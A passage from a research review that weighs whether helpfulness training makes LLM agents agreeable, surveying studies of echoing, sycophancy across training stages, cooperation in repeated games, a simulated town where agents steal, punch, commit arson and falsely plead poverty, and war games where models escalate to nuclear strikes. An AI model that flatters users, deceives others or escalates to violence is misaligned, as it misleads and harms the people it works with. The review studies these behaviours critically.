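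In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested whether such labels matter. Before each turn, their software relabelled the conversation from the point of view of the agent about to speak, marking each line as coming from "self" or "partner". The models, personas and schedule stayed the same. The agents drifted less from their personas, and there was no more echoing, in which one agent gradually takes on the other's language and role. The labels clearly help agents keep their roles apart, but Luo and Laban didn't measure how often agents gave in, so the labels' effect on agreeableness is unknown.

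In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied the same failure in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between agents for buyers and sellers. Depending on the model, it affected between 5% and 70% of the sales conversations. In one example, a customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training for human users contributes to the problem but didn't test this.

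Their results may fit a return to the assistant role better than sycophancy. Customers' agents slipped into the seller's role more often than sellers' agents slipped into the customer's, and serving a customer is much closer to an assistant's usual job than being a customer is. Simple mirroring should produce both kinds of slip equally often. The comparison is uneven, though, because the study tried 22 model configurations as customers and only three as sellers.

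Other evidence suggests that the user's position does not fully explain why agents are agreeable. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, models gave more weight to human experts than to other language models, a difference that would be unexpected if they treated every source as their user. Yang found that an impersonal number influenced agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did. In Smallville's published design, the software included the neighbour's words in a transcript within its request, so the neighbour was not in the user's position.

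If training made Isabella agreeable, it probably did so through a broader habit. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* suggests that training may reward models for deferring to whatever information the prompt contains, and this habit could extend to other people's opinions. Researchers could measure how much the user turn contributes by placing the same message there in one condition and in a quoted transcript in another. If the agent agrees less with the transcript version, then placing other agents' messages in the user turn does carry sycophancy over to them.

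### Explanations that don't need helpfulness training

If training for helpfulness is the cause, a post-trained model should be more agreeable than its base model when both are given the same persona and situation. The difference should appear in the first exchange and persist when another model plays the partner, whereas each rival explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Rival explanation | Observation that would favour it |
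|---|---|
| The training text describes famous experiments | Base models cooperate as much as post-trained ones in famous games, and both cooperate less when researchers disguise the game |
| The prompt rewards politeness | Agents cooperate less when the prompt is neutral and gives each character a goal of its own |
| Copies of one model play everyone | Agents agree less when different models play the characters |
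| Memory stores other agents' suggestions as the character's own interests | The character declines at first, gives in after hearing about a subject repeatedly, and declines again when researchers clear those memories |

The training text could plausibly explain some cooperation in standard games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart note that well-studied one-shot games are abundant in it. But it's a weaker explanation for cooperation in open-ended conversations, such as one about whether a café owner should add a networking event to a Valentine's party, because they don't correspond to any famous experiment.

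The evidence on prompts is mixed. Some prompts clearly produced the cooperation that researchers then measured. In the jersey dispute, for example, the prompt told agents to offer concessions. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, giving players a selfish goal nearly eliminated two models' pointless contributions.

However, agents given a selfish goal can still stop acting for their own side. Shekkizhar and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own score, and in their strictest prompt they also told a customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed its partner in 64% to 73% of conversations, depending on the prompt.

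Copies of one model produce more uniform conversations, though not necessarily more agreeable ones. Luo and Laban converted conversations into vectors and measured the average distance between those with the same persona. It was about 0.09 for two copies of GPT-4o mini and 0.34 for GPT-4o mini paired with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Debates provide a closer test. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how often debaters failed to agree on the right answer when they disagreed and at least one of them had it. On common-sense questions, the failure rate was 82% for two copies of Qwen, 86% for two copies of Llama and 80% for one of each. On harder academic questions, the rates were 63%, 62% and 55%. Using different models helped only slightly, so using copies of the same model is unlikely to be the main problem here.

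Yao and colleagues treat these failures as a sign of sycophancy. But their measure also counts pairs that still disagreed at the end, so two stubborn agents would do as badly as two agreeable ones. They did not test base models either, so their results can't show whether training caused the failures.

Memory is a strong alternative to helpfulness training as an explanation for agreeable characters in simulations like Smallville. Taillandier and colleagues point out that retrieving memories by similarity in meaning does not identify which ones matter most to the character's role. A memory about a Shakespeare reading is relevant to Isabella's party planning whether she or a guest suggested it, so a few conversations could be enough to make the reading look like one of her interests.

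Taillandier and colleagues don't test whether this makes agents agreeable. Memory could also strengthen an effect of training. If training makes a character more likely to accept the first suggestion, each acceptance leaves a memory that makes the next, similar suggestion seem more in character. Comparing base and post-trained models in a single exchange would miss the effect of memory, and comparing them after two simulated days would not separate it from the effect of training.

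## What changes when the same model is tested before and after that training?

In long games with payoffs, small post-trained models mostly cooperate less than their base models. They are also worse at predicting what people do after some rounds have been played. Post-training explains agents' politeness better than their cooperation, because instruction tuning makes models much more validating. None of these comparisons tested a base model and its post-trained version in the same simulated town with the same characters, so they are only indirect evidence about Smallville.

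### Predicting human decisions

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira and colleagues tested their idea that post-training moves models from what people do towards what people endorse. They used 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game. People divided sums of money, decided whether to buy from a seller who might be lying about quality, haggled over prices, and played two simple two-option games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

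For each decision in these games, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer, such as "accept" or "reject". They correlated these probabilities with people's actual choices rather than having the models play the games. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons.

Prompt format does not explain this. Base models still won by about five to one whether both models received plain text or the chat format that suits post-trained models. Telling the models to be selfish didn't help either, as base models then won 100 of 106 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

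The result reversed when there was no history. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons in one-shot games, and they were also better at predicting how people choose between lotteries. The reversal even appeared within bargaining games, where post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 in later rounds.

People in the repeated games were playing against language models, though most of them didn't know this for certain, and they may play differently against other people. The researchers also excluded comparisons in which either model gave valid answers less than 80% probability on average, or in which both models predicted badly. That left fewer than half of the 480 possible comparisons, though base models won the majority under every threshold they tried.

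None of this measures how much a model cooperates, because a model can predict that someone will defect without defecting itself. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error, so a model that overestimated the chance of cooperation by 20 percentage points at every decision would score the same as one that got the level right.

The word "normative" in the title also covers two different things. Shapira and colleagues expected post-training to favour cooperative and fair behaviour, but in the one-shot games they found that post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Their results are therefore better evidence that post-training moves models towards textbook answers than that it makes them cooperative or fair.

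### Other experiments and surveys

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect across a much wider range of behaviour. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments in which 208,021 participants gave almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people judged whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" exist. The researchers measured how probable each participant's response was according to base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

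Post-trained models were slightly worse than their base models at predicting people in almost every direct comparison. The average gap, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. The gap seems to be growing, though. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

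Binz and colleagues found that a post-trained model's single most likely answer matches people's answers less often than the base model's does. Post-trained models also tend to give more uniform answers than people do, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because uniformity alone shouldn't make the most likely answer match less often.

Centaur is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on data from human experiments. It predicted people's behavior better than it had before the fine-tuning, even in tasks that were not part of its training. So further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like, and the harm probably comes from what developers usually train for.

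In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how whole populations would answer questions, such as what share of people would flip a switch that would save five lives but kill two people. They compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Their measure of disagreement, normalised entropy, is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options.

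Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing that every answer is equally common. The advantage shrank steadily as disagreement rose and disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, which is a split of about 76% to 24% on a question with two answers. Base models did better on questions where people were more divided than that.

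Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Instruction tuning makes a model better at following the task, which they estimate adds 6.5 points on average. It also makes the model concentrate on fewer answers, which subtracts 1.7 points. The second effect is consistent with how preference training multiplies the odds of answers that raters like.

Base models are not better at this task overall. The best one scored 15.9, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model, scored 40.8. The researchers also collected the answers differently, reading the base models' probabilities directly but asking the post-trained models to state percentages.

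These findings are not fully consistent. If 37% of people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the entropy is about 0.95, so SimBench's pattern suggests that base models should predict people's choices better than post-trained models. Yet post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons in Shapira and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas. The difference in scoring may be the reason. SimBench penalises a model for getting the overall level of cooperation wrong, whereas a correlation only measures whether the model predicts more cooperation in the games where people cooperate more.

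### Cooperation at three stages of training

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training makes models cooperate more, using seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each family, they compared the base model, the version after instruction tuning, and a later version that had also received preference training or another kind of reward-based training. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. They were told in the prompt that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run points.

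When players could see the last forty rounds, both post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in all six two-option games. In the public goods game, base models contributed 57% to 60% of the time, depending on how much each contribution returned. Models contributed 34% to 43% of the time after instruction tuning and 31% to 42% at the final stage.

In the seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, post-training instead made the players more cooperative. Two players each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who made it gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Both do well if they claim a lot, yet each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average claim rose from about 40 in the base models to 67 after instruction tuning, then fell to 62 at the final stage.

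### Were the base models really cooperative?

The base models contributed near 60% of the time on average in the public goods game, but none of them contributed at that rate individually. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 contributed at least 98% of the time, Mistral about 48%, InternLM2 about 37%, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 between 3% and 20%. When the return on each contribution doubled, the base models' average rose by less than 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the post-trained versions.

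The base version of SmolLM2 cooperated about 99% of the time or more in five of the two-option games, but probably not out of principle. Its average claim in the traveler's dilemma was only 4 out of 100, which is almost as uncooperative as possible. A model that always picked the first option would produce both results if the prompts listed the cooperative choice first in the two-option games and the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, numbered the choices in that order in its public goods game and traveler's dilemma.

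The three base models that nearly always contributed also account for much of the average decline, because their rates had almost no room to rise. DeepSeekMath fell from 99% to 4% in the public goods game, but that family was built for mathematics, so its decline is little evidence about the effect of training for helpfulness. The table shows average cooperation rates in five of the games, with and without these three families.

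| Game | All seven families: base → final | Without the three: base → final |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribute to a shared pool | 58% → 37% | 28% → 47% |
| Common pool: take less from a shared resource | 65% → 23% | 45% → 25% |
| Donation: pay so that each other player benefits | 54% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| Volunteer: pay for something everyone gets if one player pays | 76% → 40% | 59% → 50% |
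| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | 87% → 78% | 77% → 75% |

Without these families, contributions to the public good rise after post-training instead of falling. Excluding the most cooperative base models biases the comparison towards a rise, yet cooperation still falls in the other four games. The few models that always gave the same answer therefore don't fully explain the decline.

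Post-trained models also responded more to what they were told about the future, at least in one game. Liu, Du and colleagues gave models the same past records but told them either that the current round was the last or that another would probably follow. In the common-pool game, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after instruction tuning and 25 at the final stage. That prospect made little difference in the public goods game.

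Some base models responded to incentives. OLMo 3's base version volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering lowered its payoff a little and 30% when it lowered it a lot, a steeper drop than in either of its post-trained versions. But the payoffs seem to have had little effect on many of these small base models. Post-training probably made them more responsive to incentives, which in most of these games favour defection in any single round.

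It is also unclear whether the base or the post-trained models behave more like people, because the study had no human players. Affonso cites an average human contribution in public goods games of about 38% of the endowment. The post-trained models are closer to that average than the base models, which over-cooperate by comparison, but the comparison is rough because the average comes from games with different payoffs and lengths.

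Each version also played only against copies of itself, which complicates the comparison. Changing the model changed its partners too, so a slightly less forgiving model could end up cooperating much less after 200 rounds. The models are also much smaller than the frontier models that over-cooperated in Affonso's games, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

### Longer memories, less cooperation

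Liu, Du and colleagues also compared games in which players saw the last forty rounds with games in which they saw only the last two. Averaged over the six two-option games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after instruction tuning and 11 at the final stage. Cooperation fell more in the post-trained versions than in the base model in six of the seven families, with InternLM2 the exception. Part of the contrast again comes from base models that almost always cooperate, because a longer history of their games mostly adds more rounds of cooperation and so gives them little to retaliate against.

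Liu, Li and colleagues named this decline the memory curse after running seven open models through four games of up to 500 rounds. When the models were shown more of the past, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. Some declines were steep. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when shown two past rounds but only 21% when shown eighty.

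If a player sees only the last two rounds, a defection drops out of the prompt after two more, whereas with eighty rounds it stays there much longer, along with any retaliation it provoked. Each new defection adds to that record, which makes the next one more likely.

Cooperation recovered substantially when invented records of cooperation replaced the real history in a prompt of the same length, so the content of the history matters and not just its length. Cooperation also tended to fall less when the models chose without writing out their reasoning first.

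In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. This suggests that looking ahead protects against the decline, but 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. However, it also cooperated more in games that labeled the choices differently, which makes simple copying less likely.

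The memory curse is compatible with the idea that memory made Isabella agreeable in Smallville, because her memories were mostly of friendly conversations. A long record of those could keep a character friendly, just as a long record of defections keeps a player suspicious.

The apparent effect of preference training also depends on whether models see earlier rounds. In one-shot public goods games, the final versions of the models in *COOPSHIFT* contributed about 9 percentage points more often than the versions with instruction tuning alone. In repeated play with forty rounds visible, they contributed about 1 point less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, the difference shifted from 3 points more cooperative to 7 points less, and the shift was in the same direction in all seven model families. A researcher who tested only single decisions could conclude that preference training makes models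 more cooperative.

### What is left of the training explanation

The training explanation fits the evidence better when "cooperative" means polite or yielding. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on successive versions of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The table gives the range across the models.

| Behaviour | Base | After instruction tuning | Final |
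|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues against it | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |

The first row, Cheng and colleagues' test of saving face, is the closest to Isabella's behaviour. Instruction tuning raised this score by 27 to 35 points, and later training hardly changed it. This is good evidence that models can learn an agreeable manner from example answers alone. But the researchers could score only the base models' coherent replies, and the user was a real questioner rather than another character.

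Preference training, the stage usually blamed, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4 points on average. However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which used a different test, reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at that stage.

The same study suggests how this can happen without raters rewarding flattery. Developers often take the preferred and rejected answers from two different models. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even when the training data had nothing to do with sycophancy. A simulation agent could become agreeable in the same way.

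Conformity has at least two origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, sometimes including someone's suggested answer in the prompt. Every base model already moved towards the suggestion, and did so more when it came from a professor than from someone described as unreliable. Models therefore don't need post-training to defer to people who seem to know better, and they probably learned to do so from ordinary human writing.

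The results were different when users pushed back during a conversation. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model. When the user suggested a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than uncertainty.

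This seems to contradict the last row of the table, where base models often gave in. But the users in that test also offered arguments and citations, and a base model may simply have continued the text in line with them.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked yielding across 741 versions of models from 30 training histories. In most histories, yielding was present before post-training, which then increased or decreased it. But post-training largely determined which questions a model yielded on, so two assistants built from the same base model may be equally agreeable on average yet yield on different questions.

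Their results also show that yielding can increase before official post-training begins. In OLMo 3, it rose sharply when developers added instruction-style examples towards the end of pre-training. The extra chance that the model would abandon a verdict when the user disagreed rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. Comparing base and post-trained models can therefore underestimate the effect of such examples, because the base model has already seen some.

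The explanation is weakest for generosity in games, although training clearly affects it. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. He infers that the training recipe matters most, but developers also use different pre-training data. Stages of post-training can also have opposite effects. In the Nemotron family, preference training lowered cooperation in long games by about 7 points, and the next stage, which rewarded following explicit instructions about the response, raised it by about 15.

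Larger models could still have become over-cooperative through post-training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that three instruction-tuned models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning first. The much smaller Llama-3-8B almost always defected. The larger models' tendency to cooperate disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

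In the study, Llama-3-8B had an internal pull towards cooperation that its last layer mostly cancelled. This correction was smaller in two of the larger models. But all four models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether the pull comes from pre-training or post-training.

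## When do agents turn selfish or violent?

The choice of model can greatly affect how agents behave. Simulated towns with identical rules have had anywhere from no crimes to almost 700. Incentives and the other agents present also matter. A Claude model kept one of those towns peaceful, while a slightly older Claude model readily used nuclear weapons in a war game where holding back meant losing territory. Agents can also agree politely with their own side while escalating against another.

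### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for up to 15 days each. Every town had ten agents with roles such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. The agents could visit more than 40 places, send messages, write blog posts, propose laws and vote on them. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The researchers chose cheaper models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, rather than each developer's best.

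Agents in these towns constantly lose energy and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also steal up to ten credits from a nearby agent, though the rules forbid theft, punching and arson. The researchers counted only successful thefts, punches and arsons.

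| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of ten | Votes on proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Between 55% and 85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | Few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, after about seven days | None |
| Mixed | 237 | 3 | Close to 55% in favour |

The totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The mixed town's total comes from Akkil and colleagues and seems to include at least one threat as well as the three listed crimes.

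Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run. Each town's general character stayed the same across runs, but the exact numbers varied. The contrast between no crimes and hundreds is therefore fairly reliable, but the totals are not.

Gemini's crime total is much higher than Grok's mainly because its town lasted longer. Crimes made up 5.3% of the Gemini agents' actions and 4.6% of the Grok agents'.

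Crime did not determine which towns survived. Agents could die only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The Gemini agents robbed and punched each other throughout the 15 days, and none of them died. They also gave each other more credits than the Claude agents did, 1.40 per agent per day compared with 0.81. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed each other, but they neglected their own survival and all died. They cast no votes and formed almost no relationships, so a low crime rate does not prove that agents are cooperating.

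The Claude town is the closest to Smallville. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, despite an instruction in the prompt not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85% as rubber-stamping. A proposal passed once six agents besides its author had backed it, and the average proposal received slightly fewer than six votes, so several agents usually didn't vote, and some of them may have disagreed.

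The Claude agents committed no crimes and approved nearly every law, but they sometimes deceived each other in conversation. Akkil and colleagues had a model flag possible deception in the logs of all five towns, then checked the flags against records such as the credit ledger. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 messages in which an agent begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none. They confirmed seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The 18 messages came from only a handful of episodes, because a plea to five neighbours counts as five messages, and the Grok town had much less time to produce any.

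### What the prompts encouraged

The prompts gave agents in all five towns reasons to break the law. Each agent had to maintain its influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating people as ways to do so, while noting that physical violence was criminal. The instructions for some roles went further. Those for Anchor, the conflict mediator, were to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations listed among the methods. Those for Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, were to "take what you can".

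In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately punched back. About an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, stole credits from Anchor. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules. The retaliation continued until the town died out, which fits the earlier finding that a long record of defections makes further defections more likely.

These agents were not obviously out of character. In the Claude town, Anchor had the same instructions and never landed a punch in 15 days, which was lawful but arguably too cooperative for its persona. The prompts contained conflicting instructions, so the crime totals partly measure which instruction each model prioritized.

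### Claude agents in mixed company

Two agents in the mixed town, Kade and Lovely, ran on Claude. In their combined 8,168 actions, Kade committed three violations and Lovely committed none. Flora and Mira, who both ran on Gemini, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

Kade broke the rules on the tenth day, after Flora had set fire to Kade's home and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora, then stole Flora's credits twice. Akkil and colleagues see this as an example of "normative drift", in which an agent's behaviour comes to depend on the norms of those around it. They conclude that developers can't judge a model's safety by testing it in isolation.

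The conclusion may be right, but Kade's three acts are weak evidence for drift. Kade acted against one agent that had repeatedly provoked it rather than robbing people in general, which looks more like retaliation. Claude Opus 4.6 also retaliated reliably in Affonso's games. Nobody set fire to anything in the all-Claude town, so the agents there may have been just as ready to retaliate but never had a reason to.

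The Grok agents changed much more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but their roles differed too. In the mixed town, Grok played only three of the ten characters, and Gemini played Anchor and Flora, who were involved in the Grok town's first fights. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade's violation rate was 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. That comparison shows that the model matters, but the two Kades also lived in very different towns. To separate these influences, researchers would have to rotate the models through the roles in several mixed towns.

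### Reasoning models that free-ride

Agents can also be selfish without breaking any rules, by leaving others to contribute to a shared pool. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, each agent first chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward and punish each other. Each agent then put up to 20 tokens into its group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally.

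If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. But if everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens, including an allowance for rewards and punishments, rather than the 40 it would have if nobody contributed. An agent can spend one token to punish another agent, which takes three tokens from the target, or to reward it with one token.

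| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, contributed less than the ordinary models. o1-mini's explanation for one decision was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, although the prompt had not given the agents any goal. Without a goal, several models in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game were pointlessly generous, whereas o1-mini acted in its own interest.

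The ordinary models were no more cooperative than people in this game. Llama contributed about as much as people did, and the other three contributed between 13.7 and 14.9 tokens. People were much more generous than in standard public goods games, probably because free-riders could expect punishment.

The models' reluctance to punish resembles the agreeableness of the Smallville agents. People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, even selfish ones like o1-mini that contributed least.

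Reasoning itself may not cause the selfishness. o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 12.6 at the high one, although the high setting was run only once. The reasoning models in the study also all came from OpenAI, so something else in that company's training could be responsible.

### Crowded districts and unfair policies

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, included reasoning models from other developers. They placed 225 agents in a city of nine districts, each with room for 50. A resident's satisfaction depends only on density, the share of the district's places that are full:

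satisfaction = 2 × density, if the district is at most half full

satisfaction = 1.5 − density, if it is fuller than that

Everyone would be fully satisfied with 25 residents in each district. But residents prefer a district that is slightly too full to one that is slightly too empty, so their own interests conflict with the city's.

Suppose one district has 20 residents, who each score 0.80, and another has 30, who each score 0.90. A resident who moves from the first to the second gains 0.08. But the scores of the 19 left behind fall to 0.76, and those of the 30 already in the second fall to 0.88, so the city's total drops by 1.28. If someone moves from the second to the first instead, that person loses 0.06, but the total rises by 1.32.

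o1-mini, o3-mini and the small Qwen2.5 7B mostly put their own satisfaction first. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, favoured the city as a whole, even at a cost to themselves. Reasoning at length therefore doesn't always make agents selfish. The selfish agents also became more altruistic when they could read and post anonymous messages on a public board, so what they heard from others changed their behaviour.

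Every agent had instructions to consider both its own satisfaction and the city's, so the altruistic models were at least partly following the prompt. Some of the apparent selfishness may also come from poor arithmetic. Qwen2.5 7B rarely calculated expected payoffs correctly in Pham and colleagues' AI race, and it takes more calculation to see that a move would harm 49 other residents than to see that it would help the mover.

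Unfair treatment can also make agents less generous. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents helped others in many everyday situations and would pay to punish someone who had treated a third party unfairly. When a policy created inequality, they became less helpful, and the decline spread through their social network. Agents that start out cooperative may therefore become less so under unjust rules, even if nobody has instructed them to be selfish.

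### War games

In war games, where agents lead countries or advise their leaders, even post-trained models often escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight agents lead fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, all eight ran on the same model and chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The models tested are now very old, but the study is useful for judging the effect of post-training because one of them, GPT-4-Base, was a base model.

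Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions but at most 0.21% for each of the four post-trained models, and GPT-4 never launched one. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack by noting that many countries had such weapons, then adding, "We have it! Let's use it." Post-training probably makes extreme violence much rarer, but the comparison is not quite fair. GPT-4-Base received a shorter history because it could read less text at once, and base models are worse at following instructions.

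However, post-training did not make the agents peaceful. All four post-trained models had positive escalation scores from the start. This is partly because the scoring adds 4 points for military posturing and subtracts only 2 for a peaceful step. But the agents also built up their armed forces in every scenario, and that finding doesn't depend on the scoring. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned to escalate from writing on international relations, which covers how conflicts grow more than how they end.

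Newer models have gone further in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Claude escalated to battlefield nuclear strikes or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

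The game's rules explain much of the lack of concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions would usually have lost territory. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have conceded more under these rules.

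GPT-5.2 shows most clearly how the situation can change a model's behaviour. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to just above the threat of a full nuclear attack. Because of its earlier restraint, Claude and Gemini several times predicted a mild response just before it struck.

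Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, and that the prospect of certain defeat made it cross that threshold. Even then, GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, but both times the game's random accidents had escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately.

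Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that RLHF is responsible. The deadlines were also tied to specific storylines, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the time limit may not have caused the change by itself. Still, these games are better evidence about survival pressure than Emergence World, because all of its agents faced the same threat of running out of energy.

The opponent also mattered. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn of their game and finished it by the seventh. The Claude town was peaceful, but it used a different version of Claude and its rules prohibited violence, while Payne's game rewarded escalation and cast each agent as a leader who feared looking weak.

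Two further studies suggest that the situation matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that how often models chose nuclear threats or strikes depended on the model and the country it represented. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so the study placed the decision in the last round of a ten-round game. A model's refusal in conversation is not good evidence of what it will do as a character in a simulation.

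### Friendly teams and aggressive decisions

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with players simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The experts worked in 48 teams, which advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. For each simulated team, one model wrote a discussion between six players and then chose the team's actions.

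The experts engaged with each other's arguments, while the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". It persisted even when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. The players' personalities did not significantly affect their decisions, even when the prompt described all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

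But longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions a team chose minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Adding a discussion brought GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores closer to the experts', while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer. However, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and the simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than people is therefore too simple.

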